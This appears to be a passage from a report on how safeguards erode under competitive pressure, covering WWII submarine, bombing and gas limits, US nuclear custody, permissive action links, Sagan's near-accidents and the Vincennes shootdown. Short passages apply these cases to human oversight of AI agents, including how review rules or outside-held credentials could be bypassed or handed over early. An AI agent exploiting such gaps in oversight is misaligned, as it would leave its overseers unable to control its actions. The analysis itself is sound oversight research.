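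American submarines sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, totaling nearly 4.8 million tons. Japan had begun the war with about 6.3 million tons. After that success, the rule was restored only formally. The Nuremberg tribunal held that the 1936 Protocol was still in force, but Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, said during the trials that the United States would probably fight the same way again.

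The Navy also skipped live tests of its new magnetic torpedo exploder, though competition had less to do with that decision. Its Bureau of Ordnance never ran one, partly to save money and partly to keep the exploder secret. In combat the torpedoes ran too deep, went off early or did not go off at all. The Bureau, which had both built the weapon and judged whether it worked, blamed the crews' aim. Lockwood's submarine force, which had to use the torpedoes, eventually ran its own tests with fishing nets and underwater cliffs, but crews did not have reliable torpedoes until October 1943.

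### British bombing from 1939 to 1942

No treaty on air warfare was in force in 1939. Jurists had drafted rules at The Hague in 1923, but governments never ratified them. Britain mostly set its own limits. In June 1938 Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told Parliament that airmen should attack only military targets they could identify, and should take reasonable care to avoid civilians nearby. When war broke out, President Roosevelt appealed to both sides not to bomb civilians, and Britain agreed on condition that its enemies did the same. For the first months, the Royal Air Force (RAF) attacked warships and dropped leaflets over Germany.

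The limits then loosened in steps:

1. On 15 May 1940, the day after German bombers destroyed the center of Rotterdam and with the front in France giving way, the War Cabinet allowed attacks on industry in the Ruhr.
2. In late August 1940, German bombs fell on central London, probably by mistake, and Winston Churchill, by then prime minister, sent bombers to Berlin.
3. In December 1940, after the German raid on Coventry, the RAF made the center of Mannheim itself the target.
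4. On 14 February 1942, the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Air Chief Marshal Charles Portal added the next day that crews should aim at built-up areas and not at dockyards or factories.

Heavy losses in daylight had driven British bombers to fly at night. In August 1941 David Butt, a civil servant, compared more than 600 photographs from raids with what the crews had reported. Of the crews who believed they had attacked their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. For more than a year, then, crews had been under orders to bomb only identifiable targets, which they had no means of doing. The government could have concluded that night bombing was not worth continuing, but it chose instead to target whole cities, which were large enough to hit.

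Retaliation explains the early steps fairly well, since each followed a German attack. It explains the 1942 directive less well, because the heaviest German bombing of Britain had ended nine months earlier. Rivalry among the British services also mattered. The RAF had justified its independence from the Army and Navy by arguing that bombers could win wars, and both services wanted its aircraft for other work.

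### Poison gas in two wars

Governments first banned gas at The Hague in 1899, when they prohibited asphyxiating shells that nobody had yet developed. According to Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence*, delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches. Germany argued that gas was no crueler than tearing soldiers apart with artillery. Britain released its own chlorine five months later, and by 1918 all the main armies on the Western Front were using gas, mostly in shells.

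Countries restored the ban on gas in stages after the war. Chemical companies and the armies' gas departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets, and opponents of gas repeated the same frightening stories. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon, but US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes pushed through a treaty clause that completely banned its use. The treaty never took effect, but the clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Protocol left countries free to make and store gas, and many of them reserved the right to use it in retaliation.

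Italy had joined the Protocol and still used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, so many people expected gas to be used in the next European war. Armies hardly used it on European battlefields, although Nazi Germany murdered civilians and prisoners with gas on an enormous scale in its camps. Japan used gas against Chinese troops. British leaders considered using it at least twice. In 1940 the government prepared to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed in Britain. In July 1944 Churchill asked the chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded study of using gas against Germany. They advised against it, and he reluctantly dropped the idea.

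### Legro's comparison

In *Cooperation under Fire*, the political scientist Legro (1995) compared the limits on submarines, bombing and poison gas to explain why enemies in a total war kept some and broke others. He argues that this depended on each military's organizational culture, meaning its beliefs and customs about how to fight. In a 1997 article, *Which Norms Matter?*, he compared this explanation with one based on the strength of the rules themselves.

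He graded each rule on three qualities. Specificity is how clear and simple the prohibition is. Durability is how long it has lasted and how well it has survived violations. Concordance is how widely governments accept it in treaties and diplomacy. The submarine rule was the strongest, because it was detailed and almost every naval power had signed it. The gas rule ranked second, and the bombing rule was the weakest.

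For culture, he looked at what each service had planned, practiced and written in its manuals before the war, and asked whether the forbidden method fitted its preferred way of fighting. This order of work matters. If he had inferred a navy's culture from what it did in the war, the explanation would have been circular. In simplified form, the comparison for Britain and Germany looks like this:

| Limit | Strength of the rule | British military culture | German military culture | Result |
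|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Strongest | Favored battleships, with submarines secondary | Favored submarine attacks on trade | Germany broke it early; Britain followed in part |
| Bombing | Weakest | Favored bombing the enemy's homeland | Favored air support for the army | Britain pressed to widen the bombing |
| Gas | Middle | Hostile to gas | Hostile to gas | Both held back |

The submarine limit was the strongest rule but among the first to break down, so a rule's strength doesn't explain how long it lasted. Strategic advantage doesn't predict the results well either. Germany started the war with only 57 submarines, too few to cut off Britain. Britain had good reason to keep both sides from bombing cities, because its air force was smaller than Germany's and London was within easy reach of German bombers after the fall of France.

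The bombing case is less clear than the table suggests. German aircraft devastated Warsaw in September 1939, before Britain had bombed any German city. Legro can treat that attack, like the one on Rotterdam, as support for an advancing army, but the distinction would have made little difference to Warsaw's residents. If a military's culture permits bombing a city in one kind of campaign but not in another, predictions based on that culture depend heavily on how the analyst describes the campaign.

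American submarines are a harder test of Legro's theory. Their captains had trained to attack warships, and many believed that an enemy could hunt them down as pirates if they torpedoed a merchant ship without warning. Richard Voge, a submarine commander, recalled that the order was as startling as the Japanese attack and that he had expected to fight an "ethical war". The captains' culture favored restraint, but Stark's order overrode it in an afternoon. The Navy's war planners, however, had worked on a blockade of Japan for thirty years. Legro's theory holds if the planners' culture is the one that counts, but to predict the order in 1940, an observer would have had to know which part of the Navy to study.

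Crews remained cautious for a time after the rule was lifted, because an organization's habits take longer to change than its rules. The submarine force spent much of the first year replacing timid captains and inventing tactics for attacking merchant ships.

### Retaliation, usefulness and taboo

The limit on gas was the only one of the three that held in Europe, so it has the most competing explanations. Price and Tannenwald, who make a parallel argument about nuclear weapons, report near-agreement among historians on three causes: each side warned that it would reply in kind, governments and the public found gas abhorrent, and the armies were not ready to use it.

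Fear of retaliation surely helped deter gas attacks. German chemists had discovered nerve agents, far deadlier than anything the Allies had, but Hitler's advisers wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, ignorance of a rival's strength can make a race safer, and this may be a real case. But Price and Tannenwald ask why leaders feared a gas attack more than the fire raids and submarine attacks they were already provoking. They also point to the Pacific, where gas would have been very effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels and, they say, Japan posed no threat of retaliation. Until May 1945, though, an American gas attack in Asia might have given Germany an excuse to use gas in Europe, which weakens the example.

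The low military value of gas is a weaker explanation for restraint. Wind can blow gas back, masks defeat much of it, and contaminated ground slows an attacker who has to cross it. Armies still judged it useful on many occasions, as when Britain planned to use it to defend its beaches. Its drawbacks probably made restraint easier but were not enough to produce it.

Richard Price attributes the restraint on gas to a taboo. Each ban was easy to agree to because it seemed to repeat the previous one, and over time governments came to see gas as a weapon that civilized countries do not use on one another. Price and Tannenwald argue that this stigma kept armies from adopting gas as a standard weapon and so left them unprepared to use it in 1939. The taboo was weakest where Europeans were fighting people they did not regard as equals, which accounts for some of the exceptions. Italy, for example,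 excused its gas attacks on Ethiopia by calling the country uncivilized.

The taboo on poison gas seems to have grown stronger as gas went unused. Price told BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement* that people never got used to pictures of gassed civilians as they did to pictures of bombed ones. After the 2013 gas attack in Syria, Price (2013) argued that the outcry had reinforced the norm and noted that both sides denied responsibility. A denial does show that the user expects condemnation. But if both non-use and denied use count as evidence for the taboo, little could count as evidence against it. A better sign of decline would be a government that used gas, admitted it and faced no penalty.

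Price and Legro disagree less than they appear to. If law and public disgust kept gas out of training and planning between the wars, then the military culture hostile to gas that Legro found in 1939 was partly a product of the rule against it. A rule would then have most of its effect in peacetime, by shaping what soldiers practice and what they regard as their job. But unpreparedness explains why gas wasn't used early in the war better than why it wasn't used at the end, because by 1944 the main powers had large stocks of it.

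### The four questions, and the limits of three cases

| | Submarines | Bombing | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned the safeguard? | Treaty states jointly, with no enforcer; in practice each country's high command | The British cabinet | Treaty states jointly; in practice heads of government |
| Could the users waive it? | Yes. Stark did so with one order | Commanders needed the government's consent, but crews who couldn't find targets broke it anyway | Governments could, field commanders could not |
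| Did it cost speed? | Yes, at every attack, and it exposed the submarine | Little time, but it ruled out most targets that crews could hit at night | Very little |
| If it lapsed, what restored it? | Treaties after 1918; after 1945, only on paper | Nothing during the war; a 1977 treaty banned area bombing | Revulsion and treaties after 1918; it then held in Europe |

Legro's comparison has the advantage of holding the governments, the period and the war constant, but the weapons differ in many ways, and with only three of them several explanations fit. The military advantage a government gave up by obeying explains which limits held about as well as culture does. The submarine rule made attacks on trade nearly impossible, while the gas rule took away a weapon that generals didn't much want. The cases also affected one another, since a British government that was already burning German cities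 had less need of gas. These cases can't be used to estimate how often safeguards fail under pressure.

The submarine rule failed even though it was clearly worded and many states had signed it. Britain's civilian leaders, rather than its military, controlled the limits on bombing, but they loosened those limits themselves. Keeping such decisions away from the front may delay the abandonment of a safeguard, but it offers little protection once the people at the top feel the same pressure as the military.

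For AI agents, Legro's theory implies that human review should last longest where it matches what a service already regards as good practice. This is an inference from very different technology. A headquarters in which senior officers have always examined subordinates' plans closely might keep doing so when an agent writes the plan. A unit that prides itself on speed would be more likely to ignore the review requirement even while it remained in the manual, as US submariners came to ignore Article 22.

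Written limits returned in peacetime, as Armstrong's model would predict when competitive pressure drops. By 1936 the major naval powers had renewed the submarine rule, and most of them had joined the ban on gas. When the pressure returned, only the gas ban held in Europe.

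## Control of nuclear weapons during the Cold War

Between 1950 and 1960 the United States loosened several safeguards on its nuclear weapons. Over the next decade it tightened some of them again, although its rivalry with the Soviet Union continued. Unlike the limits on submarines and gas, these safeguards must have been restored by something other than a return to peace.

### Always and never

The central difficulty is that a nuclear weapon should always work when the president orders its use but never go off by accident or without authority. Weapons engineers call this "always/never," and Sandia, the laboratory that develops locks and safety devices for American weapons, titled its own documentary *Always/Never* (Burr, 2014, *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*).

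These aims conflict. A lock that stops a rebellious colonel from firing a missile also stops a loyal one whose headquarters has been destroyed. Keeping armed bombers in the air protects them from an attack on their runways, but they can crash with their bombs on board. In September 1962 General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a closed session of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that the military always faced a dilemma between adequate control and enough responsiveness to make the weapons effective.

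Competition favored making sure that nuclear weapons would always work when ordered over making sure that they would never be used by accident or without authorization. Planners could count the minutes that a safeguard added to a launch and compare them with the flight time of a Soviet missile, about half an hour. They had no such figure for the accidents it prevented, which might be decades apart.

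### Civilian custody

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the bombs to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Military officers had to undergo a full FBI investigation before they could look at even a bomb casing. Civilian custody did little to hinder the military at first. In 1947 the United States had nuclear material for 13 bombs, and preparing an attack would have taken weeks regardless of who held the bombs, according to Wellerstein's *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012).

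In June 1950, shortly before the Korean War, President Truman gave the military 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear cores for training. Later that year he sent others to Britain, Guam and several aircraft carriers, but kept the cores in the United States. In April 1951 he sent a few complete weapons to Guam without first consulting the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1953 President Eisenhower released enough cores to match the assemblies the military already held. He left the most powerful bombs with the AEC in 1955, but a year later the AEC agreed that military officers could act as its "custodians". Civilian custody was then partly nominal, because the officers holding the bombs for the AEC belonged to the military, which wanted to use them.

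According to a short history of these changes that White House aide Sam Belk passed on in 1961 (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*), the AEC last made a concerted effort to defend civilian control in the spring of 1956. But it later asked the military to use dummy bombs in exercises, because it feared an accidental explosion. The Joint Chiefs replied that only real weapons would keep crews ready, and Eisenhower sided with them in November 1960. By then the stockpile had grown from about 1,000 weapons to about 18,000 in eight years, and the AEC held less than a tenth of it.

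Wellerstein attributes the transfer of nuclear weapons from civilian to military custody to many small decisions rather than a single one, and gives three causes. First, the Soviet bomb and the worsening Cold War made speed seem more important. Second, later AEC commissioners trusted the military more than their predecessors had, or thought the dispute over custody was less relevant. Third, early bombs had a removable core that a civilian could keep in a separate building, while later ones were sealed. But designers could have kept the cores removable if civilian custody had been the priority, so the design change was partly a result of weakening civilian control as well as a cause of it.

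The small steps resemble the drift that Vaughan described at NASA, except that a president approved most of them and knew what he was giving up. Rivalry clearly mattered in 1950 and 1951, but its influence is harder to judge later, when the AEC had largely stopped objecting.

### Permission in advance

After the bombs were moved to military bases, officers still needed the president's order to use them. On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved guidelines for exceptions. Drafts in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) show that officials intended the exceptions for attacks that left no time to consult him.

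The detailed instructions, which officials revised until May 1960, covered a handful of senior commanders, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe. If they couldn't reach the president, these commanders could use nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad. Their authority ended once they could reach him. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume this authority through accident or misinformation. He thought extending it to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out".

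However, the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet-led armies had overrun those forces in West Germany with tanks and cut off communications, a general could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. The danger was greater because the United States also planned to use thousands of nuclear weapons for air defense, a plan that the National Security Archive (2010) links to the same advance authorizations.

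Eisenhower accepted these risks because he trusted his commanders and believed that Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction. Few people outside the government could have questioned that judgment. Historians published the first references to the instructions only in the early 1980s, and the text stayed secret until 2001.

### The missile gap and the alert flights

In the late 1950s many American officials feared a missile gap, a large Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. Intelligence agencies projected in 1959 that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 such missiles on launchers by mid-1961. A surprise attack on that scale might have destroyed the American bombers at their bases. The Strategic Air Command therefore began keeping some bombers armed with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock. By 1961 about a dozen B-52s were flying at any given time.

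The fear was mistaken. In June 1961 the agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. In early September intelligence officials warned in a paper published by the State Department that this was probably too high. Later that month the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, as reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Emery-Xu and colleagues put the true number at four, which would make even the revised estimate too high.

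Air Force intelligence dissented and kept its estimate of about 50 Soviet launchers, rising to about 250 by mid-1963. It cited the Soviet missile's early availability and good test record. Its reasoning was not absurd, but its estimate deserved more suspicion than the others because the Air Force operated the bombers and missiles that a large Soviet force would have justified.

The missile gap explains only some of the loosening. It accounts well for the alert flights, which were a response to a specific fear of missiles, but it can't account for most of the change in custody. The AEC had already lost the argument over custody by 1956, a year before the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile.

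### The inspection of 1960

During the 1950s the United States also spread nuclear weapons among its NATO allies. American law required it to keep possession of them until war began, but in practice allied aircraft stood ready on runways with American bombs already attached and an American sentry nearby.

Late in 1960, members of the Joint Committee visited 15 nuclear installations in eight countries with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At a German air base, Agnew asked a young American guard what he would do if the German pilots ran out to take off without permission. The guard wasn't sure, and Agnew later recalled telling him to shoot the bombs.

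The Committee's study called American custody "fictional", according to a State Department summary that the National Security Archive has published. It also found commanders' communications inadequate. Chairman Chet Holifield later recalled a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's supreme commander in Paris. The State Department official who summarized the study wrote that members had found what many of them hoped to find. The members did already have strong views about civilian control, but the executive branch soon acted on their central complaint. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements were legal and halted further deliveries to allies until plans for locks were under way.

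The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy objected to the secrecy of the change as well as the danger. Holifield told Lemnitzer that most members of Congress believed the law was in force when the military was in fact avoiding it. He preferred to amend the law openly, which the Eisenhower administration had refused to do, arguing that a clearer law would limit its freedom of action. At the same session, Senator Wallace Bennett warned that local pressures could gradually weaken custody until it existed mostly on paper.

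### Electronic locks

On the trip, Agnew had suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands. The weapons laboratories quickly developed it, and it came to be called a permissive action link. It is a lock on the weapon itself. In the early version for missiles and many bombs, an electromechanical switch kept the warhead inoperable until someone entered a preset number. As a stopgap, some bombs got only a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug.

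Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the locks in May 1962. His memorandum, attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), lists four possible aims, in order of difficulty:

1. Stop a single disturbed person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle.
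4. Make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seizes it.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a disturbed individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. Protection against seizure would have to wait for a mechanism that destroyed the weapon when someone tampered with it. He offered five programs. The smallest would cost about $3 million and cover Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. The largest would cost about $23 million and cover every weapon assigned to NATO, including those of American forces. Kennedy chose the largest on 6 June 1962 in National Security Action Memorandum 160. The program received the government's highest priority the following March, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

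The military accepted locks on weapons that foreigners might get hold of, but resisted them on others. Lemnitzer said that a hurriedly developed device could in effect disarm American forces. If an explosion destroyed a headquarters or cut its communications, troops would be left with weapons they couldn't use. The Committee agreed with him about weapons that only Americans held, such as those on Navy ships. It had wanted protection against saboteurs, coups and unstable allied governments, and thought that Kennedy's program went too far.

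Wiesner answered the objection about communications by arguing that headquarters could send the number by the same route as the order to fire, which had to exist anyway if anyone was to control the weapons. In an emergency, headquarters could also release the number early to the American custodian in the field, restoring the previous state of readiness. These options made the lock easier to accept, but its protection depended on who held the number. The lock prevented a local commander from acting alone while a distant headquarters held the number, but stopped only outsiders once the number was in the commander's safe. A government could therefore tighten or loosen the safeguard by changing who held the number, without altering the weapon.

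Locks also allowed the government to take risks that it had stopped taking. By May 1962, with plans for the locks in hand, Kennedy had decided to resume sending weapons to allied forces, according to the National Security Archive's *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962). In Stafford and colleagues' model, this would be risk compensation, because each weapon became safer but more of them went to places where somebody might misuse them.

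Distrust of allies and a determined committee explain the start of work on locks better than the discovery that the Soviet Union had fewer intercontinental missiles than expected. The inspection, the Committee's report and the laboratories' first work on locks all came before the estimate of September 1961. This timing does not fit the idea that safeguards return when a rival turns out to be weak. The estimate also confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. The United States put its first locks on weapons in Europe, where its estimate of the Soviet threat had not fallen. The lower estimate of intercontinental missiles may still have helped Kennedy to press on.

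### Two people, and eight zeros

The two-person rule met less resistance. It forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each person must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. In the launch centers for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, two officers had to turn keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule requires extra staff but adds only seconds to a launch, and unlike a lock, it doesn't depend on a message from outside. However, two people can conspire. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told Burr that two crew members could have composed a valid launch order for the entire strategic missile force.

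Minuteman missiles got locks much later than nuclear weapons in Europe did. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on the locks until it had a feasibility study, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Blair has long maintained that when the missiles did have a code, the Air Force set it to eight zeros. According to Blair (2015), every crew knew the code and had to set it on a panel in the launch center before turning their keys, and the use of all zeros ended in 1977.

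Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Air Force disputed Blair's account after members of the House Armed Services Committee asked about it. The military replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair had worked in the launch centers and described the equipment in specific terms, which gives his account some weight, but the eight zeros remain unproven. The denial covers only that code, however, and doesn't establish that the missiles had a code their crews did not know. If Blair is right, the Air Force met a demand for a lock by installing one, but gave everybody the code.

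### Crashes and the end of the alert flights

The alert flights lasted for more than six years after the missile gap disappeared. The Air Force had some reason to continue them, because the agencies had predicted in September 1961 that the Soviet force would grow to between 75 and 125 launchers by mid-1963. Some bombers crashed, including a B-52 that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961. One of its two bombs went through all but one of the steps needed to detonate.

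In January 1966 a B-52 on airborne alert collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain, and dropped four hydrogen bombs. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. A third landed intact, and the Navy spent weeks searching the sea for the fourth. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed ending the alert flights, partly because missiles and early-warning radar had made them less necessary. The Joint Chiefs and the Strategic Air Command objected, and the flights continued on a smaller scale. In January 1968 another B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. Within days the United States stopped flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert.

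The accidents were only part of the reason the safeguard was restored. The Palomares accident contaminated an ally's territory, but it wasn't enough to end the bomber flights. By 1968 the United States had hundreds of land-based missiles in hardened silos and others in submarines, so it could give up the flights without losing its ability to retaliate. The crash at Thule probably settled the matter, but the case for the flights had already weakened as bombers became less important.

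Bombers still stood on runway alert with weapons aboard. In the early 1970s two Sandia engineers, Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy, warned that a fire could set off a weapon's internal battery and arm it. They brought burned circuit boards from real accidents to their briefings. Military officials resented the warning, and it took years to affect deployments. In the 1980s the Navy chose a conventional explosive for its Trident II warhead that was more sensitive to accidents than a heavier alternative, which would have cut the missile's range or the number of warheads it carried. The engineers in these disputes had the expertise and independence of a good tester, but they had no power to keep a weapon from being fielded.

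### Sagan's near-accidents

No American nuclear weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. This makes the arsenal a hard case for pessimists such as Perrow, and Scott Sagan chose it for that reason. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan searched military archives and interviewed officers, and found many more close calls than the public record had suggested. Several came from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962:

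- A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and raised a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm and sent pilots to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The intruder was a bear.
- At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Air Force went ahead with a scheduled missile test while it fitted nuclear warheads to other missiles there. Soviet observers could have mistaken the test for an attack.
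- At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, crews were hurrying to get the first Minuteman missiles ready. They rigged the equipment so that they could launch without the separate confirmation that its designers had required.

The Malmstrom case bears most directly on competitive pressure, because a unit that wanted to be ready bypassed its own safeguard during the Cuban Missile Crisis without a waiver from the president or any senior commander. Sagan also found that one precaution created a risk of its own. One of the alert bombers regularly circled the early-warning radar at Thule so that commanders could tell an attack on the radar from a communications failure. If that bomber had crashed into the radar and its bombs had exploded, the accident would have looked just like an attack.

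Todd La Porte, a political scientist who studied organizations with unusually good safety records, replied in 1994 that Sagan had misrepresented his group's position. La Porte and his colleagues had asked how such organizations keep failures rare and had never claimed that the organizations could eliminate failures. Another reply is that every incident ended safely. The officer reached the runway in time, which can count as evidence that several layers of protection work.

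Both replies have some force. Sagan's cases can't yield a probability of disaster, because nobody knows how many thousands of alarms and exercises went as planned. But a safe outcome is weak evidence of a sound system when it depended on a car reaching a runway before the aircraft took off. The cases are better evidence about behavior. They show that people under pressure will alter safeguards within their reach, and that their superiors may not find out until later.

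### Promises about AI

Governments now worry that short warning times could similarly lead militaries to use AI in nuclear decisions. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China jointly affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision itself. Congress adopted a similar policy in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

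These commitments still stood in 2026. In a May report for the review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, the Trump administration reaffirmed the American policy, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (reviewed July 2026) lists the joint statement with China among current commitments, and also lists statements by Russia, India and Pakistan. But it found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) likewise found that states have no shared understanding of terms such as human control.

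The differences in wording would matter if an AI agent read radar and satellite data, discarded what it considered noise and told the president that an attack was under way. The American promise covers this work because it informs the decision. The joint statement with China may not, because a person still decides. A promise to keep a human in control also does not specify which human decides, what information they have or how long they have to think. Eisenhower's advance authorizations would satisfy the joint statement, because a general would still be making the decision.

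Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the leadership, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The pressure could also grow because the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to modernize their arsenals (Kimball, 2026, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*). So far, though, these governments have given up little by making the promises, because none has said that it needs a machine to make the decision.

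### The four questions

| Safeguard | Who owned it? | Could the users waive it? | Did it cost speed? | If it lapsed, what restored it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian custody | The AEC, under the president | No, but presidents gave it up in stages | Yes, before weapons could be loaded | Nothing; locks later did part of its work |
| The president's approval for each use | The president | Some commanders, if they couldn't reach the president | Yes, at the moment of use | No public repeal of advance authorization |
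| Locks on weapons in Europe | The president; higher headquarters held the codes | Not without the code | Little, if the code came with the order | New in 1962, after an outside inspection |
| Two-person rule | The armed services | Not officially, but crews at Malmstrom bypassed a related check | Seconds | Did not lapse as a rule |
| No armed bombers in the air in peacetime | The president and the Air Force | Not without high-level approval | Yes, minutes in an attack | Two crashes, once missiles had made the flights less necessary |
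| Human control of nuclear use | Each nuclear-armed government | Its leaders could | Possibly, in a short-warning attack | Has not openly lapsed |

The delay each safeguard caused predicts part of this pattern. Civilian custody delayed the military most and disappeared, while the two-person rule delayed it least and survived. But the locks for Minuteman missiles came years later than those in Europe, even though they would have worked in much the same way. The locks in Europe came sooner because Congress and the White House feared what allies might do, whereas few people outside the Air Force pressed for a check on its own crews.

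For an AI agent, the equivalent of the lock would be a technical permission held by an office outside the unit that uses the agent, such as a credential the agent needs to send an order. This could outlast a rule that an officer must read every plan, because it adds little delay and doesn't depend on the officer's attention. It would share the lock's weakness, because in a crisis the outside office might hand over the credential early, or the unit might already have a copy.

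## Accident investigations of air defences, submarines and the Space Shuttle

People who review a machine's advice rarely leave a record of how carefully they did it. But after a fatal accident, investigators collect data tapes and sworn testimony, and can sometimes establish who looked at which screen and for how long. Inquiries into two air-defense systems show how people reviewed a machine's advice when they had a few minutes or less. Inquiries into the loss of a submarine and two space shuttles cover checks that organizations had months or years to carry out.

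### From radar contact to launch

The US Navy's Aegis system and the US Army's Patriot both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors to them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, and Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describe much the same steps for an engagement:

1. The radar detects an object, and the computer opens a track, a running record of its position, height and speed.
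2. The system sends a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft's transponder should answer it automatically.
3. An operator or the software uses the track and the reply to decide what the object is and whether it is hostile.
4. The software ranks the threats.
5. In semi-automatic mode, nothing fires until an operator approves. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.
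6. While the missile is in flight, an operator can still abort it.

The Patriot air defence system's semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, while its automatic mode puts the human on the loop, as a supervisor. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, where software is more likely to mistake one object for another. Yet its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence what the computer does.

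### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. There was a human in the loop, since the captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key himself.

The ship's tapes recorded an airliner climbing steadily in its assigned corridor, but the crew told Rogers that it was an F-14 fighter descending toward them and speeding up. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) traces how this happened. An operator briefly received a military transponder code that intelligence reports linked to Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from another aircraft on the ground, because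 the operator had left the equipment pointed at the airfield while the airliner flew on. Only one officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight. A petty officer then began reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude. Rogers's chief adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him, and later testified that he had reacted to reports from people he knew to be reliable.

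Rogers knew about the aircraft for roughly four minutes, while also directing the fight with the gunboats. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he held off because it was not giving off a fighter's radar signals. He decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report that it was descending. Crist thought the false reports might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had been decisive.

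A Navy medical team suggested that stress had led the petty officer to reject information that didn't fit the expected attack. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on the design of the displays. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. The Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Track numbers may also have caused confusion. The system appears to have renumbered the airliner's track and given its old number to a US Navy aircraft landing elsewhere, so anyone who asked about the old number would have heard about a descending plane.

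The design explanation is well supported, because even Crowe, who defended the captain, recommended looking into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screens. It doesn't fully excuse the adviser, whose own console had the information needed to correct the report.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but according to Crowe, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and people had to make that judgment. Aegis gave the correct altitude but did not indicate to the crew that the aircraft was an airliner.

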